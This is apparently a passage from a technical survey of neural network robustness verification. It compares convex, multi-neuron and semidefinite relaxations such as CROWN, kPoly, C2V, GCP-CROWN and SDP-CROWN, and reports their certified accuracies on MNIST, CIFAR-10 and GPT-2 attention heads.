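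*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) treats scores and values jointly. The method bounds the output of a single attention head along a chosen direction while each token varies within a small ball. It introduces a new variable for every product of two uncertain quantities, including each attention weight multiplied by the change in its token. These variables form a symmetric matrix, which the relaxation requires to be positive semidefinite. The products of any set of real numbers satisfy this condition, and it rules out many combinations of values that no such set could produce.

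A small example shows how the condition ties several products together. With all four variables in [−1, 1], the expression

x1·y1 + x1·y2 + x2·y1 − x2·y2

is never more than 2. The McCormick planes bound each product separately and allow 4. The matrix condition, together with the limit of 1 on each square, reduces the upper bound to 2√2, or about 2.83.

For the softmax, let t_j be the logarithm of the weight a_j. The relaxation bounds a_j from below by e^(t_j) and from above by a chord of the exponential. Conic solvers can represent the lower bound exactly. The chord's largest error is roughly proportional to the square of the range of t_j. Ataei proves that the error of the whole bound also shrinks with the square of the perturbation radius. The output changes in proportion to the radius, so the error becomes a smaller share of that change as the radius shrinks.

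The analysis also shows that the product of query and key is the main difficulty. If the query is fixed, the exact worst case is easy to compute. The output can reach a level λ only if the sum of e^(s_j)(h_j − λ) over all keys can reach 0, where h_j is the value of key j along the chosen direction. Each term depends on one token, so the verifier can maximise the terms separately and search for the highest possible λ. If the query varies too and tokens range over boxes, the problem is NP-hard even for two tokens. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can always compute the worst case to within 1/200 of the output's range once the score can vary by a moderate amount, between 1.12 and 2.

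Ataei tested the relaxation on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, using five prompts of 19 to 22 tokens. The perturbations were balls around the normalised tokens that each head reads, each with a radius proportional to the length of its token vector. The table gives the median error, as a share of the output's range of movement, for heads that attend to five tokens, all perturbed, including the query. The comparison methods, CROWN and α-CROWN, used Wei and colleagues' softmax bounds.

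| Radius relative to token length | Intervals | CROWN | α-CROWN | Conic method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7.2 | 0.083 | 0.072 | 0.009 |
| 0.2% | 9.1 | 0.186 | 0.159 | 0.019 |
| 0.5% | 15.3 | 0.636 | 0.527 | 0.048 |
| 1% | 19.2 | 2.17 | 1.72 | 0.098 |

The conic bound was tighter than both versions of CROWN in all 5,760 comparisons, half of which used a fixed query. It was also far slower. In the table's setting, it took a median of 22 seconds per head, compared with 0.01 to 0.02 seconds for CROWN and 0.2 to 0.7 seconds for α-CROWN. The time grows quickly with the number of tokens, reaching 115 seconds for nine tokens and 382 seconds for thirteen. At 382 seconds per head, all 144 heads would take about 15 hours for one prompt, position and radius.

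For one prompt, increasing α-CROWN's rounds of slope optimisation from 20 to 500 changed its median disadvantage by less than 0.1%. Ataei attributes much of the looseness to bounding each operation separately at its own worst point, although no single input reaches all of those points. For example, layer normalisation rescales each token by the spread of its entries. When a token varies within a ball, any one entry can change by the full radius, but they cannot all do so at once. Bounding the entries separately therefore overestimates the second-order term of the variance, by a factor of 767 for a token with 768 entries, as in GPT-2 small.

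### Distance from deployed language models

No experiment described here verifies a whole language model that generates text. Liu and colleagues come closest to verifying a complete network, but their models only classify text and have at most six layers. All except TinyBERT also use a normalisation that leaves out the variance. Rezazadeh and Davoodi's image models have one attention block and at most 49 tokens. Ataei uses the real weights of GPT-2 small, but verifies each head in isolation and computes conic bounds for at most 13 tokens at a time. The full model has 12 blocks and accepts up to 1,024 tokens, and current language models are far larger.

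The perturbations are also very different from the changes that users or attackers make to text. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a small ball around a word's vector may contain few meaningful words, so a proof for the ball may cover hardly any real substitutions. Ataei shows that, for a single attention head, computing the exact worst case over lists of allowed substitutions takes polynomial time even when the query varies, which avoids the hardness found for boxes.

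For large language models, Rezazadeh and Davoodi point to methods that certify a filter placed around the model against a limited class of harmful prompts, and to others that give statistical guarantees over a distribution of prompts. Neither kind covers every input in a region by analysing the transformer's own computation.

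## The loss that remains with the best single-neuron relaxation

Optimising the slopes of the lower lines brings a verifier closer to the bound that full triangles would give. Salman and colleagues proved in 2019 that no verifier in a large class can give a tighter bound than one of this kind, whether it works with lines, curves or dual problems. They named this limit the convex relaxation barrier and used more than 22 CPU-years to measure how far it is from the exact value on ReLU networks.

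### The optimal layer-wise relaxation

The result concerns verifiers that relax each activation function σ separately, over the interval [l, u] between its pre-activation bounds. Let σ_low be the greatest convex function that never exceeds σ on this interval, and let σ_up be the least concave function that never falls below it. The pairs (z, y) with

σ_low(z) ≤ y ≤ σ_up(z)

form the convex hull of σ's graph, which is the smallest convex set containing it. For an unstable ReLU, this is the triangle. For tanh on a wide interval around 0, each boundary follows the curve part of the way and a straight segment for the rest, so the hull is smaller than any region between two lines.

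Using this hull at every neuron gives the optimal layer-wise relaxation. The argument that no other method in the class can beat it has three steps:

1. With the pre-activation bounds fixed, every convex relaxation of a neuron contains the hull, so no other relaxation gives a higher lower bound on the margin.
2. Solving the same kind of problem exactly for every neuron's pre-activation bounds, layer by layer, gives the tightest bounds the class allows, and tighter bounds shrink every later hull.
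3. A method that solves the relaxed problem only approximately, as backward substitution with a single lower line does, cannot exceed the exact solution.

Interval bounds, DeepZ, Fast-Lin, CROWN and DeepPoly therefore all share one ceiling.

The relaxation is optimal only for each activation function separately. The convex hull of all the values the whole network can produce is usually smaller than the set the relaxation allows. Minimizing over that hull would give exact bounds, because a linear function has the same minimum over a set as over its convex hull. But computing the hull is no easier than verification itself, as Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020) point out in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*.

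### Why duality does not help

A dual method does not avoid the ceiling, even though it can start from the exact problem and keep the real activation function. It moves the network's equations into the objective, each with a multiplier, as in Wong and Kolter's dual. The best choice of multipliers gives the dual optimum.

Salman and colleagues proved that three numbers are equal: the minimum of the optimal layer-wise relaxation, the optimum of that relaxation's dual, and the optimum of the exact problem's dual. Once the equations have prices, each neuron contributes a separate minimisation of the form

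μz − λσ(z), for z in [l, u].

This expression is linear in (z, σ(z)), so its minimum over the graph equals its minimum over the graph's convex hull. Replacing the graph with its hull therefore leaves the dual of the exact problem unchanged.

The maximum of x1 and x2 shows this in numbers. Keep the real ReLU and put a price μ on the equation a = x1 − x2. The upper bound on x2 + c is then

max over x1, x2 of [ μx1 + (1 − μ)x2 ] + max over a of [ ReLU(a) − μa ].

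For μ between 0 and 1, the first term is 1 and the second is the larger of μ and 1 − μ. Their sum is smallest at μ = 0.5, where it equals 1.5, the same bound the triangle gives. At this μ, a = −1 and a = 1 both attain the maximum in the second term. The midpoint of their points on the graph is a = 0, c = 0.5, the same impossible assignment as before.

The theorem requires the input region to be convex and σ_low and σ_up to have limited steepness. The usual textbook condition for a relaxed problem and its dual to agree is that some point lies strictly inside every inequality. Salman and colleagues proved the equality without this condition because a relaxed network may have no such point. For example, if a neuron's input can only be −1 but its stated bounds are [−1, 1], the triangle closes to a single point at that input.

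The dual of the exact problem requires that no two outputs of an activation layer depend on the same input. ReLU, ELU, sigmoid, tanh, step functions and polynomials meet this condition when applied to each neuron separately, as does max pooling over windows that do not overlap. Softmax does not, because each of its outputs depends on every input.

Within these limits, a faster solver or a new dual formulation can reach the optimum sooner but cannot pass it.

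α-CROWN can beat a linear program that keeps the pre-activation bounds fixed, but the barrier is a stronger benchmark because it uses linear programming for those bounds as well. *Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (2024) says that α-CROWN matches this limit, which holds only if its search finds the best slopes. The full search has a separate set of slopes for every neuron's bounds. To keep the number of variables manageable, *Beta-CROWN* (2021), which extends α-CROWN to problems split into cases, shares slopes among neurons in the same layer. This can leave its bounds below the ceiling.

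### Measuring the ceiling

Salman and colleagues computed the optimum for ReLU networks by solving linear programs for every neuron and then one for each rival class. They estimated that a network with 10,000 neurons needs about 100,000 programs for ten images, which would take roughly 11 days at 10 seconds each. They ran about 100 million jobs on a cluster of 1,000 machines.

Their first experiment measured robust error on MNIST, the share of test images that a network misclassifies either as they stand or after some allowed perturbation. A verifier gives an upper bound on this share, and an attack gives a lower bound. They used projected gradient descent as the attack, which repeatedly shifts an image in the direction that most lowers the correct class's score relative to the others, while keeping the image inside the ball. An exact verifier with a one-hour time limit gave both upper and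 lower bounds.

The networks had been trained in three ways: normally, on perturbed images found by the attack (adversarial training), or with Wong and Kolter's relaxation. The greedy method in the last column is also Wong and Kolter's.

| Hidden layers | Training | Radius | Error without perturbation | Attack | Exact verifier | Best relaxation | Greedy method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 100 | Normal | 0.03 | 2.05% | 20.37% | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
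| 2 × 100 | Adversarial | 0.1 | 3.33% | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| 1 × 500 | Adversarial | 0.1 | 4.18% | 11.51% | 14.36–30.81% | 60.14% | 67.50% |
| 2 × 100 | With the relaxation | 0.1 | 4.09% | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
| 2 × 100 | With the relaxation | 0.3 | 39.22% | 57.29% | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

For the adversarially trained network with two hidden layers, all the extra computation lowered the certified error by about 10 percentage points. The true error is at most 34.37%, so for at least 27% of the test images, the network is robust but the best relaxation still failed to prove it. A weak attack is therefore not the main reason for its failures.

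There is much less to gain on the network trained with the relaxation at radius 0.1, where the exact error is 14.45% and the greedy method is within 4 points of it. At radius 0.3, the best relaxation comes within 0.4 points of the exact error, while the greedy method is 7 points away. Solving the linear programs helps there, but the network misclassifies 39% of images even without a perturbation.

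A second experiment compared the largest radius each method could certify with the smallest radius at which the attack succeeded. On MNIST, for networks with normal or adversarial training, the attack's radius was 1.5 to 5 times the best certified radius. For one small convolutional network with normal training, the mean certified radius rose from 0.0150 with the greedy method to 0.0189 with the best relaxation, while the attack's mean radius was 0.0527. For networks trained with the relaxation, the ratio was below 1.5. On CIFAR-10, the median gaps correspond to ratios of about 1.3 to 2.1.

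These ratios come from only ten images per network. The search for a certified radius also stopped once it was accurate to within 5% of the greedy radius, so the gain from the best relaxation may be slightly larger than reported. The true safe radius lies between the certified radius and the radius the attack found, so the ratios overstate the relaxation's error if the attack missed smaller harmful perturbations. The robust-error experiment is stronger evidence because its exact verifier avoids this problem.

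### Where the loss comes from

Salman and colleagues identify three sources of looseness: the boxes over which a verifier relaxes each layer, the recursion from one layer to the next, and the unstable neurons.

In the running example, the bound of 1.5 on the maximum comes from the box. A relaxation over the true set of pairs (a, x2) would bound the maximum by 1. The layer-wise relaxation keeps some correlations, because its linear programs contain the affine equations between layers, but it loses the correlations within a layer when it sets each neuron's l and u.

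Recursion passes errors forward and can enlarge them. Let M be the maximum of x1 and x2, and suppose the next layer computes ReLU(M − 1). M never exceeds 1, so this neuron is stable and always outputs 0. But the triangle relaxation allows M to reach 1.5, which makes the neuron look unstable and lets its output rise to 0.5. If the following layer multiplies that output by 10, the error becomes 5.

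Each unstable neuron also adds error because its triangle contains points that are not on the neuron's graph. Splitting the example at a = 0 removes this error, because the maximum is x1 on one side and x2 on the other, and both are at most 1. Keeping the correlation between a and x2 would have removed the same error. The sources of loss therefore overlap, and the loss cannot in general be divided among them.

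Boxes and unstable neurons can evidently cause a large loss by themselves. In the experiments, the network with one hidden layer had exact pre-activation bounds, so recursion did not affect its result. Its best certified error was still 60.14%, although the true error is at most 30.81%.

Depth can make the loss worse. Among adversarially trained networks with 100 neurons per layer, the median certified radius was 33% below the attack's with two hidden layers and 64% below it with nine. For convolutional networks trained the same way, the gap stayed at about 36% when the number of convolutional layers doubled.

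### Methods outside the framework

The barrier does not apply to exact verifiers, case splitting, methods based on how quickly a network's output can change, or randomised smoothing, which adds noise to inputs and gives guarantees that hold with high probability. Relaxations that treat several neurons jointly can also be tighter than the barrier allows, although Mao and colleagues later proved that they remain incomplete even when they relax each whole layer optimally. One relaxation outside the framework rewrites each ReLU as a quadratic constraint and solves a semidefinite program. It is sometimes tighter than the layer-wise optimum, but it can also be looser, for example when a layer contains only one neuron.

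A less obvious exception comes from Ehlers's idea of adding the violation as a constraint. The ceiling assumes bounds that hold for every input in the region, while a proof by contradiction needs only bounds that hold for inputs violating the property. Suppose the maximum in the running example could be at least 1.2. The triangle gives

x2 + c ≤ (x1 + x2 + 1)/2,

so x1 + x2 must be at least 1.4. Neither input exceeds 1, so both are at least 0.4 and a lies in [−0.6, 0.6]. The triangle for this narrower interval bounds the maximum by 1.3. This is still too high, but it forces x1 + x2 to be at least 1.8 and a to lie in [−0.2, 0.2]. A third triangle gives a bound of 1.1, which contradicts the assumption and proves the property. Each step uses an ordinary triangle, yet together they prove a limit of 1.2 where the optimal layer-wise relaxation stops at 1.5.

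### Later evidence on the gap

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues confirmed that the gap is large on seven other networks and then narrowed it by adding inequalities that involve all of a neuron's inputs, including the missing c ≤ 1 − x2 in the running example. Their OptC2V method adds these inequalities to the linear program, while FastC2V uses them in backward substitution. The table shows how many of the first 1,000 test images each method proved robust on five of the networks. The last column counts the correctly classified images on which an attack failed, which is the most that any verifier could prove robust.

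| Network | Radius | Triangle linear program | FastC2V | OptC2V | Attack failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 6 × 100 | 0.026 | 201 | 279 | 429 | 842 |
| MNIST, 9 × 200 | 0.015 | 307 | 392 | 528 | 911 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 0.12 | 242 | 274 | 436 | 746 |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 0.3 | 743 | 691 | 771 | 831 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 2/255 | 373 | 390 | 398 | 482 |

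The triangle program proved most of the possible images on the two robustly trained networks in the last rows, but at most 38% of them on each of the other networks. OptC2V closed between 23% and 46% of the gap between the triangle program and the attack's limit on all seven networks, and took 1.2 to 4.1 times as long as the triangle program. FastC2V proved more images than the triangle program on six networks and was faster on all seven, taking 57 seconds per image instead of 2,825 on the 9 × 200 network. Linear programming with triangles is therefore often a poor use of computing time, even though it gives the tightest bounds possible with a single-neuron relaxation.

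For Euclidean perturbations, Chiu and colleagues reduce the loss from boxes by keeping the slanted shape that an affine layer gives its set of possible values. On five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, their method improved verified accuracy by 17% to 57.5% over earlier methods. They warn that case splitting and extra linear constraints typically lose much of their effect as the perturbation radius grows, because more neurons become unstable and their relaxations loosen.

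## Constraints that tie several neurons together

In the running example, relaxations that treat each ReLU separately cannot give an upper bound below 1.5 on the maximum of x1 and x2. Adding the constraint c ≤ 1 − x2, which involves another neuron in the same layer, lowers the bound to the exact value, 1. The constraint c ≤ x1 is also sound, and it raises the lower bound on the margin x1 − c from −0.5 to 0, which is also exact.

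A person can spot these two inequalities in a network with one unstable neuron, but a verifier has to find useful inequalities among thousands of neurons. Each inequality it adds takes time to compute and to use.

### Enclosing small groups of ReLUs

k-ReLU, published by the DeepZ group in 2019, was the first multi-neuron relaxation. It takes up to k unstable neurons from one layer and encloses all their inputs and outputs together. Each neuron is either on or off, so a group has at most 2^k cases, and in each case the outputs are linear in the inputs. The ideal enclosure is the convex hull of all the cases.

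Relaxing two neurons together can remove error that relaxing them separately introduces. Bollig's network for the maximum recovers an input x as y1 − y2, where y1 = ReLU(x) and y2 = ReLU(−x). If x ranges over [−1, 1] and each ReLU has its own triangle relaxation, each output can take any value from 0 to 0.5 at x = 0, so y1 − y2 can be anything from −0.5 to 0.5. In the exact network, y1 = x and y2 = 0 when x is positive, and y1 = 0 and y2 = −x when x is negative. Both cases satisfy y1 − y2 = x, so their convex hull does too, and a verifier that uses this hull recovers x with no error.

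k-ReLU does not help with the maximum in the running example. As Mao and colleagues point out, it groups only unstable neurons, and it sometimes reduces to the triangle relaxation. The example's only unstable neuron is c, so k-ReLU has nothing to group it with and the bound stays at 1.5.

A layer with 100 unstable neurons has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, so a verifier can use only some of them. Exact hulls also become slow to compute as groups grow. *PRIMA* (2021) therefore approximates the hulls with algorithms that run in polynomial time and produce fewer constraints, and it handles any nonlinear activation function. Its largest gains over earlier methods were 14% more images verified on ReLU networks, 30% more on sigmoid networks and 34% more on tanh networks. It also verified a network for autonomous driving within a few minutes.

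Tjandraatmadja and colleagues list published results for kPoly, the verifier that uses k-ReLU, on the seven networks they tested. kPoly proved more images robust than the linear program with triangles on six of them. The largest gain was on a network with six layers of 100 neurons, where the count rose from 201 to 441 out of 1,000. The exception was the large convolutional network, trained with DiffAI, where kPoly proved 736 and the triangle program 743. kPoly took between 40 seconds and 8 minutes per image on average, though on different hardware.

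### One ReLU and all of its inputs

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues keep to one ReLU at a time but include every input to its weighted sum. Suppose the ReLU computes

y = ReLU(w1 x1 + … + wn xn + b),

where each xi lies in its own interval. Let p_i be the end of that interval that makes the sum smaller, and q_i the end that makes it larger. For a set I of inputs, let ℓ(I) be the value of the sum when the inputs in I are at p_i and all the others are at q_i. Choose I so that ℓ(I) is at least 0, and choose one more input h such that moving it to p_h as well makes the sum negative. Then

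y ≤ Σ w_i(x_i − p_i) + ℓ(I)(x_h − p_h)/(q_h − p_h),

where the first sum runs over the inputs in I.

The inequality only needs checking at the corners of the box, because y is convex in the inputs and the right-hand side is linear. The right-hand side is never negative, so the inequality holds wherever the ReLU is off. If h is at q_h, the right-hand side equals ℓ(I) plus the increases from the inputs in I that are at their upper values. The true sum cannot be larger, because ℓ(I) already sets the inputs outside I to the values that make the sum largest. If h is at p_h, the right-hand side contains only the increases, and the true sum is smaller because it starts from a negative number.

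In the running example the sum is x1 − x2, so p_1 = 0 and p_2 = 1. The sum is 0 when only one input is at its p value and −1 when both are. The set {1} with h = 2 gives c ≤ x1, and the set {2} with h = 1 gives c ≤ 1 − x2. The upper side of the triangle, c ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1)/2, is the average of these two limits, so it is never tighter than the smaller of them.

The gap between the smaller limit and the triangle can grow in proportion to the number of inputs. Suppose n inputs in [−1, 1] all have weight 1, and half are set to 1 and half to −1. The sum and the output are both 0, but the triangle allows any output up to n/2. The new inequalities allow only 0. Together with y ≥ 0, y at least the weighted sum, and the limits on the inputs, they describe the convex hull exactly, so no convex relaxation can be tighter if it uses only the separate interval for each input.

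There can be far too many of them to write down. A ReLU with 100 inputs can have up to about 5 × 10^30. But a verifier needs only those that the current relaxed solution violates, and for each neuron it can find the most violated one as follows:

1. For each input, compute the fraction (x_i − p_i)/(q_i − p_i), which is 0 when x_i is at p_i and 1 when it is at q_i.
2. Starting from the smallest fraction, add inputs to I for as long as ℓ(I) stays at or above 0.
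3. Take the next input as h, and check whether y exceeds the resulting limit. If it doesn't, no inequality in the family is violated.

For the impossible assignment x1 = x2 = 1 with c = 0.5, the fraction is 1 for x1 and 0 for x2. Input 2 goes into I and input 1 becomes h, which gives the constraint c ≤ 1 − x2. The right side is 0 at this point, so c = 0.5 violates the constraint. Sorting the fractions takes O(n log n) time, and a refined version of the search takes O(n) time.

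OptC2V, the more precise of the two verifiers built on this search, solves the linear program with triangles, then adds the most violated inequality for each earlier neuron and solves again, repeating this for three rounds. It starts afresh for every bound. FastC2V uses backward substitution, which returns the worst input but no values for the hidden neurons. FastC2V therefore runs forwards through the network once to compute them, replaces a neuron's upper line wherever it finds a violated inequality, and repeats the backward pass.

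FastC2V starts from DeepPoly's lines. On the seven networks, it verified between 31 and 185 more images than DeepPoly and took 2 to 14 times as long, but always less than a minute per image. OptC2V verified 15 to 89 more images than kPoly on five of the networks, and 12 and 1 fewer on the other two. It was much slower on deep networks, averaging 58 minutes per image on the one with nine layers of 200 neurons.

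Tjandraatmadja and colleagues suggest combining their method with kPoly because the two capture different constraints. For y1 = ReLU(x) and y2 = ReLU(−x), each neuron has a single input, so the inequalities in their method reduce to the triangle relaxation and cannot produce y1 − y2 = x.

### Cutting planes in bound propagation

A cutting plane, or cut, is an inequality that holds for every assignment the network can produce but not for the current relaxed solution. Linear programming solvers accept cuts directly. Linear bound propagation needs another way to use them, because it has no list of constraints and only substitutes linear bounds backwards through the network.

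The answer is to give each cut a multiplier, as in a dual problem. Since 1 − x2 − c is never negative, adding any non-negative multiple β of it cannot lower the quantity to be bounded from above. For β between 0 and 1,

x2 + c ≤ x2 + c + β(1 − x2 − c) = β + (1 − β)(x2 + c) ≤ β + 1.5(1 − β) = 1.5 − 0.5β.

With β = 0 this is the old bound, and with β = 1 it is exact. The cut only changes the coefficients that the verifier substitutes backwards, so the pass takes about as much computation as before. Every β ≥ 0 gives a sound bound, and gradient search can improve β along with the slopes. In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) prove a general version of this for arbitrary activation functions and linear constraints on neurons from any layers.

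The remaining problem is finding good cuts. GCP-CROWN, from 2022, takes them from a solver for mixed-integer programs, which routinely generates cuts. These programs give each unstable ReLU a variable that is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off. Shmuel and Katz warn that solving mixed-integer programs might not scale to larger networks. Chiu and colleagues did not test GCP-CROWN on Euclidean balls because it cannot generate proper cuts for them.

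BICCOS (2024) gets its cuts from a search that splits the problem into cases. If the search rules out a violation with neurons 1 and 2 both on, then the constraint s1 + s2 ≤ 1, where s1 and s2 are the neurons' on-off variables, applies to every case still open. This reuses work the search has already done, but it cannot improve the bounds before the search begins.

Chiu and colleagues compared BICCOS with β-CROWN, which also splits into cases, on 14 networks under Euclidean perturbations. BICCOS verified more images on eight of them, by at most 1.5 percentage points. It usually took less than 5% longer, but took 18% longer on one network. The limit of 150 seconds per image hides part of any difference in running time. Both methods start from bounds that are weak for Euclidean balls, so this test may understate what the cuts achieve for perturbations measured pixel by pixel.

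### Multi-neuron constraints for a few chosen neurons

Generating constraints for every group in every layer can take longer than the rest of the verification. Shmuel and Katz generate them for just two or three neurons at a time. They choose the neurons with a heuristic adapted from case splitting, where a verifier also has to find the neurons whose relaxations do the most damage. Their method repeats these steps up to ten times:

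1. Bound every neuron with DeepPoly.
2. Score each neuron that is not yet fixed to one linear piece or case. Assume each case in turn, derive linear bounds on the network's output, and use the average width of the resulting output range as the score.
3. Pick the layer with the highest total score, and the two or three highest-scoring neurons in it.
4. Generate constraints on sums and differences of these neurons' outputs, each measured relative to one of the neuron's bounding lines. Two neurons have 4 such combinations and three have 20.
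5. Compute a limit for each combination in every joint case of the chosen neurons, and keep the loosest so that the constraint holds in all of them.
6. Use linear programs to tighten the bounds on all neurons with the new constraints.

Shmuel and Katz built this into Marabou, a complete verifier that splits problems into cases. They used it only to compute the initial bounds and used DeepPoly after each split, because repeating the whole method would have taken too long. They compared it with unmodified Marabou and with a version that generates constraints for groups covering nearly all the neurons. The table shows how many queries each version settled within 235 minutes, with the average time for those queries in brackets.

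| MNIST network | Queries | DeepPoly only | A few chosen neurons | Nearly all neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU, 5 × 100 | 100 | 97 (129 s) | 100 (67 s) | 40 (5,003 s) |
| Leaky ReLU, 8 × 100 | 100 | 33 (501 s) | 98 (294 s) | 0 |
| Leaky ReLU, 14 × 28 | 36 | 26 (16 s) | 29 (1,321 s) | 0 |
| ReLU, sign and maximum | 36 | 18 (6,742 s) | 18 (6,138 s) | 0 |
| ReLU, products and softmax | 36 | 10 (46 s) | 29 (54 s) | 36 (6,485 s) |
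| Leaky ReLU and sigmoid | 36 | 18 (19 s) | 27 (22 s) | 18 (50 s) |

(A leaky ReLU multiplies negative inputs by a small constant instead of turning them into 0.)

In total, the partial method settled 301 of the 344 queries, compared with 202 for DeepPoly and 94 for the version with nearly all neurons. Two-thirds of the gain over DeepPoly came from one network, the 8 × 100. The paper reports a 17% fall in average time, from 751 to 619 seconds, but each average includes only the queries that the version in question settled, so the two averages cover different sets of queries. On easy queries, DeepPoly was usually faster because the extra constraints were unnecessary.

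When Shmuel and Katz removed the multi-neuron constraints but kept similar linear programs, the total fell to 194, slightly below DeepPoly's, so the gain depends on those constraints. When they picked a layer and its neurons at random, the total was 273, so the scoring rule accounts for 28 of the 99 additional queries. All 28 were on two networks, one with sign and maximum functions and the other with products and softmax. Running one round instead of ten lost only three queries and cut the average time to 451 seconds.

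The evidence is still narrow. All six networks classify MNIST digits and have at most 800 hidden neurons. For four of them, every query concerns the same image. Shmuel and Katz leave comparisons with PRIMA and k-ReLU to future work.

### Semidefinite relaxations

All the constraints so far are linear. A semidefinite relaxation instead starts from an exact description of the ReLU that contains a product:

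y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y(y − z) = 0.

The equation forces y to equal either 0 or z, and the inequalities then force it to be the larger of the two.

To handle the product, the verifier collects the number 1 and all the variables in a vector v, and introduces a matrix V for the products of every pair of entries. The equation y(y − z) = 0 then becomes linear in V, because it sets the entry for y² equal to the entry for yz. The remaining difficulty is the requirement that V = vvᵀ, which holds exactly when V has a 1 in its top-left corner, is positive semidefinite and has rank 1. The rank condition is not convex, so the relaxation drops it and keeps the other two. Ataei's conic method for attention uses the same matrix condition.

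Any positive semidefinite matrix with a 1 in the corner is the table of average products for some weighted collection of points. The relaxation therefore lets the verifier mix several points, and the constraints on products need to hold only on average over the mixture.

For the maximum in the running example, one can write the limits on each input as x_i(1 − x_i) ≥ 0. The mixture with the highest output is then an equal mix of the points (1.207, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.207). The ReLU is correct at both points, and the output is 1.207 at each. Both points lie outside the square, but the average of x_i(1 − x_i) is 0 for each input, so the mixture satisfies the relaxed constraints. The resulting bound is (1 + √2)/2, or about 1.207, which is tighter than the triangle's 1.5 but not exact.

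Now suppose the inputs lie in a disc of radius 0.5 around (0.5, 0.5), the Euclidean version of the same region. The best mixture consists of (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), which are both in the disc, and the bound is exact.

| Upper bound on the maximum | Square | Disc |
|---|---|---|
| Triangle, with exact pre-activation bounds | 1.5 | 1.207 |
| Semidefinite relaxation | 1.207 | 1 |
| True maximum | 1 | 1 |

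A Euclidean ball suits this relaxation because its single constraint, that the squared coordinate differences from the centre sum to at most r², is linear in the entries of V. Intervals require the surrounding box, whose corners are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface in n dimensions, or 28 times as far for a 28 × 28 image.

The size of the matrix limits the use of semidefinite programs. A network with 10,000 neurons needs a matrix with about 100 million entries, and Chiu and colleagues consider semidefinite programs prohibitive beyond that size. Even on smaller networks, solving a semidefinite program for every neuron's pre-activation bounds takes too long. Verifiers therefore usually take those bounds from a weaker method, which loosens the final result on deep networks.

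### SDP-CROWN

SDP-CROWN, which members of the same team published in 2025, applies the semidefinite relaxation to one layer at a time and keeps the backward pass of α-CROWN. At each layer, backward substitution needs a linear function that stays below a weighted sum of ReLUs:

g·z + h ≤ c1 ReLU(z1) + … + cm ReLU(zm).

α-CROWN requires this for every z in a box. SDP-CROWN requires it only where the box overlaps an ellipsoid whose axes line up with the coordinates. The smaller set allows a larger constant h, and the semidefinite relaxation supplies a formula for it with one extra parameter per layer. The verifier never solves a large semidefinite program.

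Chiu and colleagues divide the remaining looseness in such methods into two parts. Geometric loss comes from using a set larger than the set of values z can take. Functional loss comes from using a linear function that is not the best for the chosen set. α-CROWN has no functional loss, since its slopes can be optimal for a box, but its geometric loss can be large.

SDP-CROWN has less geometric loss, but some remains because an affine layer usually rotates an ellipsoid. If the layer turns a disc into an ellipse that lies at 45 degrees and is ten times as long as it is wide, SDP-CROWN has to enclose it in a circle, which is ten times as wide as the ellipse in its narrow direction.

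It can also have functional loss, because it takes its slopes g from α-CROWN and improves only the constant. The disc shows how this happens. α-CROWN's upper line for c gives

x2 + c ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 0.354,

which is at most 1.207 on the disc. With these slopes, no smaller constant is sound, even for a verifier that knows the disc exactly, because the disc contains (0.854, 0.146), where the two sides are equal. But slopes of 0 and a constant of 1 are also sound, and they give the exact bound.

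### Keeping the affine image

*Affine-Image Propagation*, the 2026 paper by Chiu and colleagues, reduces both losses. Its method, affine-image SDP-CROWN, optimises the slopes freely and adds the condition that z = Wx + b for some x in the previous layer's ellipsoid, which keeps the rotated shape. For a Euclidean ball at the input, this condition describes the first layer's pre-activation values exactly, but errors from earlier layers carry over to later ones.

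The added condition brings back a large matrix. The formula for h subtracts half of a number σ, so a smaller σ gives a tighter bound. But σ must be large enough to make σI − M positive semidefinite, where

M = D Wᵀ Λ W D.

Here D holds the ellipsoid's half-widths and Λ holds one non-negative multiplier for each neuron. Checking this exactly at every step of the optimisation would take too long. The 2025 version avoids the check by setting σ to the largest multiplier times the square of the largest factor by which WD can stretch a vector. The 2026 version requires, for every row i,

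σ ≥ M_ii + Σ (l_j/l_i)|M_ij|, with the sum over all j ≠ i,

where the l_i are positive scales that the verifier also optimises. Any σ that passes this test is large enough.

Suppose a layer doubles one input and leaves another unchanged, D is the identity, and the multipliers are 0.25 and 1. Then M is the identity and σ = 1 is enough. The new test gives this value, while the old rule gives 4. The scales matter when M has nonzero entries off the diagonal. For example, if its rows are (4, 2) and (2, 1), the smallest valid σ is 5. Scales of 2 and 1 give this value, while equal scales give 6.

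The row test suits convolutional layers especially well. An entry of M can be non-zero only if its two inputs appear together in some convolution window, so most entries are zero and a graphics processor can compute the others without storing the whole matrix.

The main test uses five networks that earlier teams had trained normally or adversarially, without controlling how fast their outputs can change. The table gives the verified accuracy, with the average time per image in brackets. The attack column shows the share of images that withstood an attack, which is an upper limit on verified accuracy.

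| Network | Radius | Attack | α-CROWN | SDP-CROWN | BICCOS | Affine-image | Affine-image with splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, normal | 0.15 | 98% | 3% (2 s) | 42% (8 s) | 30.5% (112 s) | 69% (10 s) | 86.5% (27 s) |
| MNIST, adversarial | 0.25 | 98.5% | 0% (2 s) | 33% (8 s) | 3.5% (147 s) | 90.5% (4 s) | 96.5% (7 s) |
| CIFAR-10, normal | 8/255 | 75.5% | 5% (2 s) | 34.5% (7 s) | 25% (104 s) | 51.5% (21 s) | 61.5% (40 s) |
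| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 32/255 | 63.5% | 0.5% (3 s) | 9% (8 s) | 13.5% (123 s) | 39.5% (25 s) | 49% (49 s) |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv4 | 32/255 | 53% | 0.5% (3 s) | 14.5% (7 s) | 13.5% (116 s) | 37.5% (21 s) | 42% (43 s) |

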